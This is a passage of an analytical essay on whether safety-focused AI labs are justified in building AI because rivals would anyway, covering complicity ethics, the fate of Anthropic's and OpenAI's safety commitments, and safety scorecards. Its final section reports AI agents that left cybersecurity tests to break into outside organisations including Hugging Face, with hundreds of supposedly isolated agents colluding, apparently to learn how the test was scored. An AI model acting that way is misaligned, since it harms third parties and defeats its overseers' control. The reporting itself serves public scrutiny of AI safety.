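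If he is right about a rival, only the right-hand column of the table applies. The risk is 15% if the careful lab abstains and 14% if it builds, so it should build. But the case for building then rests on a difference of one percentage point, which could easily come entirely from the lab being slightly too optimistic about its own care or its effect on the rival's speed.

The reply also works better for one careful lab than for several. Suppose a reckless developer will build whatever happens, and one careful lab reduces the risk from 15% to 14% by building too. A second careful lab would take some of its staff and customers from the first and add another competitor. If its arrival raised the risk to 14.5%, it should stay out, even though it could truthfully say that the reckless developer was going to build anyway. Under Regan's principle, the two careful labs should work out together how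 best to respond to the reckless developer, perhaps by having only one of them build or by merging.

It is also hard to tell which rivals would keep building even if others stopped. From the outside, a company that builds only because it expects others to do so looks much like one that would build anyway. Two reluctant labs could each see their rival spending billions and conclude that the other lab would build regardless. Companies' statements about the risks may help distinguish the two kinds, but a developer with commercial reasons to race can also say that it would rather not.

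As Venkatesh explains it, Felix Pinkert's version of consequentialism requires people to do what is best given how others behave, and also to be disposed to do what would be best if others behaved differently. George passes this test because he would refuse the job if a more dangerous chemist weren't waiting to take it. A lab passes only if it would stop once its rivals did. It can offer some evidence of this by naming terms on which it would stop and by supporting inspections that would show whether every lab had stopped. Amodei's call in 2026 for the industry to slow down is a step toward offering such evidence. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

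He thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that someone else might develop it otherwise. He adds that some people who say this just want to be "part of the action". He prefers capability restraint, his term for slowing or halting frontier development, ideally through enforceable agreement, and does not treat stubborn rivals as a reason to let everybody build. Enforcement matters because a developer that would never join an agreement voluntarily still needs chips, electricity and permission to operate, so a government may be able to stop it.

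### Who answers for the result

Until someone stops them, each lab can say that the outcome would have been much the same without it. Jonathan Glover discusses this kind of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. If each bandit steals one person's lunch, he plainly does wrong. If each instead takes a single bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit has done, but the villagers still lose all their food. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice must count as a fraction of the noticeable harm that many such acts cause together.

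So a lab's small addition to a worldwide risk is not negligible. If a company raises the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is about eight million people now living. But the bean example doesn't settle cases where someone else would certainly have done the same thing. Glover has little sympathy for refusing merely to keep one's own hands clean, although he thinks people who say "someone else would do it" often overlook how their example influences others. On his approach, a lab that was fully replaceable and influenced nobody would probably do nothing wrong by building, but no frontier lab fits that description very well.

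Derek Parfit goes further in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal, neither person changes whether the victim dies. Parfit thinks each has still acted wrongly, because an act that harms no one may be wrong as "one of a set of acts that together harm other people". To decide whose acts belong to the set, he looks for the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

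Venkatesh points out that this condition does not apply to George. A weapons programme needs many scientists, so it would collapse if enough of the others refused, whether or not he did. The condition applies more easily to a leading AI lab. If any one of the leading developers could cause the catastrophe alone, all of them would have to stop to prevent it, so each belongs to the group. A rival's refusal to stop does not change that, because Parfit asks what would have happened if everyone in the group had acted differently, not whether they were willing to.

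Christopher Woodard also thinks people can have a reason to play their part in a good pattern of action, but only if the others needed for it are willing to play theirs. On his view, George has no such reason to refuse, since his rival will not refuse. Carlsmith's reply gives a lab the same exemption. The exemption makes sense for deciding what a lab ought to do now, since playing one's part in a plan that nobody else will follow may achieve nothing. It is less convincing as an account of who is to blame, because two developers could each excuse themselves by pointing to the other's unwillingness.

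In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a collective project are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference each one makes. His best-known example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. The argument clearly applies within a company, where researchers and managers share the project of building a model. It is harder to apply to the race as a whole, because Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to beat each other and neither intends to help the other cause a disaster. The race seems closer to harms such as pollution, which Kutz recognises come from people with no common plan, and for which he has to find a looser basis for accountability.

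Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). How much a contributor is to blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think complicity can be justified. One of their cases concerns aid agencies in Rwandan refugee camps after the 1994 genocide. Some of the killers controlled the camps and took supplies, so an agency that stayed was helping them, but leaving meant abandoning everyone else there.

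A safety-focused lab would score low on shared purpose, since it hopes its rivals will not cause a catastrophe. It would score high on knowledge, because it has published warnings about the danger. It contributes to what rivals do through the techniques they copy, the pressure it puts on them and the investors it attracts to the industry. But complicity covers only the wrongs of others. If the lab's own model causes the disaster, the lab has committed the wrong itself, like Pedro, who was one of those who fired.

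These theories disagree most about a lab that correctly believes it has reduced the risk from 15% to 14%. Under Glover's approach, the lab would get credit for the one-point reduction. Under Parfit's principle, it would also be among the developers whose choices together raised the risk from 1% to 14%. But Parfit keeps the ordinary reasons for doing good, so he could still think the lab should build. Kutz would ask whether the developers were really acting together. Lepora and Goodin could accept that the lab was justified overall and still say it owed something for its contribution.

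Venkatesh keeps both judgements by applying utilitarianism to groups as well as to individuals. On his view, George ought to take the job, but scientists as a group ought to refuse such jobs, and George feels torn because he belongs to that group. Similarly, each lab might be right to build while the labs together are wrong not to stop. But competing companies have no common procedure for making decisions, so it is not obvious who has failed in the group's duty. Venkatesh argues that a collection of people can count as an agent before it has organised itself, and that its first duty may be to organise itself.

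He also notes that groups act mainly through rules backed by sanctions, and that rules with arbitrary exceptions are hard to enforce. It might be slightly better if every scientist except George refused weapons work, since the programme would end and his family would still have his salary, but no profession could enforce a rule that exempted only him. A rule allowing only the most careful lab to build would be similarly hard to enforce unless someone outside the labs decided which lab that was.

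## What became of the labs' promises

Since nobody outside the labs decides who may build frontier AI, each lab has written its own rules and judged for itself when they apply. The history of those rules is a rough test of the integrity objection. Williams complained that a utilitarian can keep a commitment only until other people's projects make breaking it the better option. If he was right, a lab that builds AI because "someone worse will do it" can be expected to break later commitments for the same reason whenever they become hard to keep.

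A dropped promise confirms the prediction only if the lab dropped it because of what rivals did, or what it expected them to do, since companies drop promises for many ordinary reasons. If a lab keeps a commitment that puts it at a disadvantage, even though a less scrupulous rival is ready to step in, that counts against the prediction.

| Commitment | What happened | Did the lab cite rivals? |
|---|---|---|
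| Anthropic's reluctance to advance the frontier | It released a leading model in March 2024 | In part |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards (2023) | It made the pledge conditional in February 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic's reluctance to take Gulf money | It sought Gulf investment from 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | It kept them in February 2026 | No, though rivals had accepted broader terms |
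| OpenAI's promise to assist a careful project close to AGI (2018) | It has never invoked the promise | No |
| OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research (2023) | It disbanded the team in 2024 | No |
| OpenAI's limits on releasing risky models (2023) | It added an exception in April 2025 | Yes |

### Reluctance to push the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early backers believed it had promised not to advance the frontier. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, collected their accounts in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor, understood Amodei to have made a commitment. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same understanding, according to Samin. The writer Gwern recalled Amodei explaining in October 2022 that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only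 second-best ones and let somebody else go first.

These are recollections of private conversations. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority at the time but never an explicit policy. The first two versions of Claude fit either account. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its peers on most common tests.

Competition explains part of the change. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said it had begun to offer Claude publicly because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Releasing a model that is behind the leaders probably does little to speed them up, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a model that takes the lead.

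Amodei (2026) makes a different argument for leading in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push others to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better when the company is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the effect but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. He also points out that if the race to the top works for a company in second place, as Amodei says it does to some extent, there is less reason to lead.

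Anthropic gave up its reluctance to take the lead because it came to think it could do more good from the front, not simply because a worse company would otherwise have released the same model. But that reasoning also makes what Anthropic should do depend on how other companies will respond, and it would justify taking the lead again whenever Anthropic fell behind.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made its main promise in the first version of its RSP, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains how it worked. Anthropic defined levels of capability and the protections each required, which it called AI Safety Levels. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

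Even then, Anthropic said in a footnote that it might loosen the limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it widened this exception to cover any frontier developer whose failure to use equivalent safeguards created a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, since it would add little to the danger, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to regulate.

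Most of the other changes in 2024 and 2025 had little to do with rivals. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help no longer automatically triggered stronger protections, because Anthropic no longer thought the level it had first chosen was dangerous enough to require them. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and added a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research.

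Samin objects to how Anthropic made some of these changes. Anthropic removed its promise to prepare financially for a pause without noting the removal in the changelog. It had also promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise in October 2024 but didn't acknowledge this until March 2025. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model to need its third level of protection, it narrowed the security requirement to exclude theft by employees with access to systems that handle a model's weights. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.) These changes made the policy easier to meet, but the prediction is about commitments that a lab drops because of rivals, and Anthropic gave other reasons.

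Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is much closer to what Williams would have expected. In it, Anthropic says it had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", though this overlooks the exception in version 2.0. It argues that it faces a "collective action problem", because if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* much the same, and Firstpost quotes the company as citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

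Anthropic therefore used its original reason for building AI to justify withdrawing its most important limit on how it would do so. It changed the commitment because of how it expected its rivals to behave, before any reckless competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and becoming irrelevant. It writes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

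Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

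Neither promise applies in a close race where even one competitor is careless, which is the situation the "better us than them" argument describes. That situation is the most likely one if leads last only a few weeks. The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic will no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has released a comparable one. The policy does not commit Anthropic to either continuing or stopping in that case.

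Anthropic's promise to hold back if its competitors are safe resembles the disposition that would let reluctant labs escape the assurance game, but it applies only when Anthropic is nearly sure that the others will behave well. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors and is 90% confident, independently, that each is careful. It is then only 66% (0.9⁴) confident that all four are, which is hardly strong evidence. In the earlier two-lab example, holding back was the safer choice on much weaker assurance than that.

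Defenders of version 3.0 have several good points. Anthropic always said that it would revise the policy, and it announced this change before any model had put it in breach of the old version. The new version also requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and in some cases to let outside experts review the reports. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies are already creating, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, must both approve. In that case it must also describe in the report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use the "better us than them" argument casually.

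The roadmap has produced at least one result. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the goal did not require it to slow down or give up a sale, so this is weak evidence about whether it would keep a commitment that did.

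thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In a second post on the policy, thezvi says people had relied on those promises when making important decisions, and calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also notices a problem with separating what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It presents the recommendations as what would keep catastrophic risk low, so if it does less than it recommends, it is doing less than it thinks safety requires.

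In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

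For AI that can speed up research this much, version 3.0 recommends that every developer have security strong enough to keep even top-tier states from stealing its models. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and publish what it finds. The original pledge required a pause if protections were inadequate at a threshold, but version 3.0 would require one only if Anthropic were also clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors were careful. Later that month, Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run, which the policy did not require.

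### Money from the Gulf

Amodei gave the clearest statement of the reasoning Williams worried about in a July 2025 message to staff, which *Wired* published. He told them Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. A year earlier, CNBC had reported that the company ruled out Saudi buyers when FTX's bankrupt estate sold its Anthropic shares, although an Abu Dhabi fund bought some of them. Amodei had also called for democracies to lead in AI, and he expected people to accuse him of hypocrisy.

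Amodei wrote that he had wanted to prevent AI companies from competing for Gulf money and data centres, but that this had failed. Other companies were going ahead, and without the money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He wasn't happy about it, but he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

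He tried to limit what he was accepting, arguing that building the largest data centres in the Gulf would give its rulers direct power over AI, whereas a purely financial investment would not. He recognised that investors who might contribute again later would have some "soft power" over the company. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to "hold firm" if investors asked for them. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led part of the round in February 2026.

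Anthropic doesn't seem to have promised never to take this money, so it probably didn't break a promise. The limits Amodei set were sensible. But he hoped nobody would take the money, saw that others were taking it, and concluded that his company had to take it too, in a less objectionable way. The same reasoning would apply if the investors later asked for a small concession that competitors had already granted.

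### OpenAI's commitments

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This almost reverses the "better us than them" argument. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might be enough to trigger the promise. George could do something similar by letting the other candidate have the job if that candidate turned out to share his scruples.

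OpenAI has never invoked this promise. It came closest in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Sam Altman reportedly approached Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, and he declined. OpenAI can reasonably answer that nobody agrees on what AGI is or how close any company is to it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, and a company that builds AI because it distrusts its rivals is unlikely to decide that one deserves its help. Samin points out that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation has no similar clause.

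OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to working out how to control AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead this Superalignment team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the work, reported that month that the team had never received its promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

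OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups, and less than one of the four years had passed, so in principle it could still have supplied the computing power. With the team gone, that is not very persuasive. But OpenAI did not blame a more reckless rival. Its products needed the same chips, and ordinary commercial pressure is enough to explain what happened. Competition made those products more urgent, but that is true of almost any company that sells something. The case supports a general distrust of corporate promises more than it supports Williams.

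OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fits the prediction better. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

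Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. With version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, three leading labs had made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers did, so one careless release could give all three a reason to relax them.

Each exception is easy to defend on its own. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, another company may protect very few people by refusing the same help. Together, though, the exceptions reproduce the pattern Williams compared to Gresham's law, because each lab can truthfully say it is responding to somebody worse and adding only a little to the risk. OpenAI requires itself to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least learn when the standard had fallen, but OpenAI itself judges whether its other conditions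 are met.

### A contract refused

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. The company did not allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities, according to The Indian Express. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that if Anthropic refused, it could lose its Pentagon contracts or be labelled a "supply chain risk", which might restrict its role in defence programmes. Rivals had already signed broader agreements, according to City AM.

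Amodei refused two days later in a public statement, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He objected to only two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He supported other military work and thought autonomous weapons might eventually be needed, but he did not consider current AI reliable enough for them. He said Anthropic would help the department move to another supplier if it stopped using Claude.

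Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million. After the refusal, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. Anthropic sued in March, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. The dispute also brought Anthropic considerable public sympathy, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

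Within hours of the deadline, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the department's classified networks. Altman said it included protections against mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Critics doubted that these protections were as strong as Anthropic's limits, because OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes. Within days OpenAI revised the wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

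The prediction fails in this case. Anthropic could easily have argued that it was better for a careful company to supply the Pentagon than for a less careful one to do so without limits. It knew somebody else would take the contract, and even offered to help with the handover, but it still refused, much as Williams thought George should. Its public refusal may also have done some good, since OpenAI then had to explain and tighten its own terms.

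One possible reason Anthropic kept this commitment and dropped the one about pausing is that the two are of different kinds. Its military limits restrict what its own models will do, regardless of what a rival is willing to do. But in version 3.0, Anthropic justifies its safeguards by their effect on the total risk from all developers, so a rival's conduct is always relevant. The military limits are the kind of commitment that Williams wanted to protect.

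What the labs stood to lose may also explain the difference. A lab can lose a customer and stay at the frontier, but a long pause in training could end its influence. To a lab that accepts premise 4 of the "better us than them" argument, any promise that threatens its place at the frontier will look self-defeating. This explanation is incomplete, because the supply chain label could have threatened Anthropic's place too. Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, which depends on several such contractors for computing power. The company took a serious risk, though it could hope a court would reduce it.

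Either way, the prediction seems too broad. Accepting "someone worse will do it" once did not lead Anthropic to accept it every time. Anthropic accepted it when a commitment threatened its ability to compete and the company had justified that commitment by its effect on overall risk.

### Broken promises and reluctance overcome

Samin thinks the record justifies the harsher conclusion that Anthropic's leaders are untrustworthy. He argues that their reasons for changing their minds sound right, but the changes nearly always bring them closer to what an ordinary competitor would do. If they were only learning about a confusing subject, he would expect some changes in both directions. He also cites Anthropic's lobbying against parts of proposed safety laws and its use of secret non-disparagement agreements.

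Joe Carlsmith, writing in late 2025, before version 3.0, takes a more charitable view of Anthropic's early reluctance to push the frontier. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he agrees that if the company made a commitment and broke it, that is bad in itself and a reason to expect less of its other safety commitments. But he thinks Anthropic made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggests that its reluctance was sincere, though not absolute. He thinks benefiting from a sincere reluctance that other reasons later outweigh is different from breaking a promise.

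The distinction between stating a preference and making a promise is sound. If someone says he would hate to move abroad and then takes a job in another country, he hasn't lied to anyone. If he promised his family that he would stay, they have a legitimate complaint, even if the job is good. Whether Anthropic's investors have a similar complaint depends on what Amodei told them. They may have read too much into vague remarks, or he may have let them believe something convenient. But someone raising money to build a dangerous technology ought to correct that kind of misunderstanding, so even the innocent explanation reflects somewhat badly on the company.

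Carlsmith's distinction is much less useful for defending Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause, because Anthropic published that pledge, called it a commitment and repeated it through several revisions. The company's best defence is that it had published a procedure for amending the policy, so people who relied on the pledge should have known it could change. That makes the change legitimate under the company's rules, but it also means the pledge was never as firm as it sounded. Carlsmith had not studied the earlier revisions in detail and thought they might have been reasonable, but he still took them as a warning about relying on voluntary policies, especially as competition intensifies. He is also wary of any argument for Anthropic's good influence that depends on the company doing something that would cripple its business.

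Whether anybody broke a promise matters less to the integrity objection. Williams wasn't accusing utilitarians of dishonesty. He would have expected them to be genuinely reluctant, and then to give way because rivals had moved ahead. Reluctance that has given way once is also poor evidence that the next reluctance will last.

Readers of Samin's critique complained that "untrustworthy" is too vague, because he never says what standard he applies or how other companies compare. They also thought he should have considered more carefully whether the leaders had simply changed their minds. He accepts that other frontier companies behave worse. But a company that justifies its existence by its greater care invites a higher standard than its competitors', so it needs to show more than that it is better than OpenAI.

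His argument about direction is stronger, but the pattern also has an innocent explanation. If competition did increase every year, an honest company that gave weight to it would also move in one direction. And not every change has gone that way. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require testing and auditing of advanced models. In 2025 he wrote that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency. By November 2026 he was again asking for mandatory tests and audits, and now also wanted the authorities to be able to stop a company from training or using a model (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Along with the refusal in February, this suggests that Anthropic's drift towards its competitors is reversible.

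### Promises made in late 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must make models more capable at a slower rate so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Anthropic committed, without waiting for its rivals, to let independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. In his November essay, Amodei added that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Meanwhile, staff could still use the model for safety and security research if they had found it safe enough for internal use.

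These steps count modestly against the prediction because Anthropic did not make them depend on its competitors, which is a change from February. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* contrasts them with Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did the same, which the blog had called a promise the company would never have to keep. But outsiders cannot easily check the new steps. Anthropic decides whether work counts as safety research or as making models more capable, and the same project may do both. According to thezvi, the evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because both companies want to protect their trade secrets.

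Amodei has also made a promise about stopping. He believes that people can build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no condition about rivals, so on its face Anthropic would stop even if somebody worse carried on. In the same sentence, though, he says that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Critics have also asked what evidence would change his mind. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognise that safety had become impossible, or why he would then act on it. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the worst case might look like the best one until very late, which makes the promise harder to rely on.

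In the November essay, as thezvi quotes it, Amodei accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants Congress to require any developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and to let the authorities extend the wait. Such a law would apply to Anthropic's American rivals too, and remove much of the company's stated reason for withdrawing its own pledge.

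## Whether safety-focused labs have been more careful

Until Congress passes such a law, the case for a safety-focused lab depends on premise 3, that the lab is more careful than the companies that would otherwise build powerful AI. A lab can break promises and still be more careful than its rivals, so testing this premise requires comparing the lab's conduct with theirs.

### Two scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on safety. The institute, a nonprofit that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments, collected evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts on AI and its governance graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

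Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 points, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. Anthropic led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers.

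These results support premise 3, but how strongly depends on which companies Anthropic means by "them". Anthropic leads OpenAI by just over a third of a letter grade and the failing companies by more than a whole grade. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and they thought Mistral's leaders sometimes dismissed the most serious risks. If Anthropic mainly displaces companies like these at the frontier, it could reduce the risk a good deal, but the index suggests a much smaller benefit if it displaces OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Nobody can convert a letter grade into a probability of catastrophe, so the index doesn't provide the numbers that the model of entry needs.

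The method has weaknesses too. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. A company can also raise its score by publishing more, and Anthropic leads partly because of its transparency and detailed safety framework. eWEEK cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a company's models perform in use.

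A company can also rank first without being careful enough. No company scored above a C- on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI. That is slightly better than in the December 2025 edition, when every company got a D or an F in that area, according to Fortune (2025). But the reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate" and criticised all four leading American labs, including Anthropic, for weakening their pledges to pause.

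They also criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. In February, Anthropic defended two limits against the Pentagon, on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither limit would stop a customer from using Claude to help plan a strike that a person had ordered.

An earlier comparison ranked the leading companies differently. Starting in 2023, the White House persuaded AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, Anthropic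 24 and Google 23. The companies met 16 on average, and Apple, in last place, met four.

| Company | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | White House commitments, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 83.3% |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | C (2.01) | 76.7% |
| Meta | Fourth place | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | Not rated | 73.3% |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | Did not sign |

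A gap of one indicator between OpenAI and Anthropic means very little. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company, then settled the disagreements with their co-authors. The scores also depend heavily on disclosure, since a company got no credit for a precaution it kept private. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to say little about its security. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two indicators out of three. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the companies' scores.

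Some of the credit was easy to earn. Companies that made no audio or images could get full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they presumably wanted to advertise anyway. Only Google and Inflection got credit for giving their trust and safety teams real authority. The study therefore can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements require companies to report such changes.

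The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Large, prominent companies may have more reason to document their precautions, and more staff to do it, whether or not they care more about safety. Anthropic is well ahead of the weakest companies on both scorecards, but it has no convincing lead over its closest competitors on either.

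### When agents reached outside systems

The two scorecards rely on evidence from before July 2026, when the public learned that AI agents at leading labs had been breaking into other organisations' computers. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own.)

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. This happened during a cybersecurity test, which the agents had no permission to go outside. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI later said its models had also hacked four other services, which it did not name (Fortune, 2026).

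METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

In September another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but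 they had not verified this.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The first cases dated to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR has been investigating the Anthropic cases too.

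Based on what the companies and METR have disclosed, the Hugging Face attack was worse than any incident at Anthropic. Amodei says incidents at other companies, including his own, were similar but less severe. He is not a neutral judge, but METR's finding that hundreds of agents worked together supports his claim.

Anthropic has less of an advantage in how quickly it found and disclosed its incidents. OpenAI's victim told the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic reported its own breaches, but at least three months after the earliest ones and two weeks after Hugging Face had brought the subject into the news. Anthropic was slow either to detect the breaches, if it learned of them only in July, or to disclose them, if it knew in April.

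Both companies began as careful alternatives to somebody else, but that was not enough to keep their agents inside their tests.

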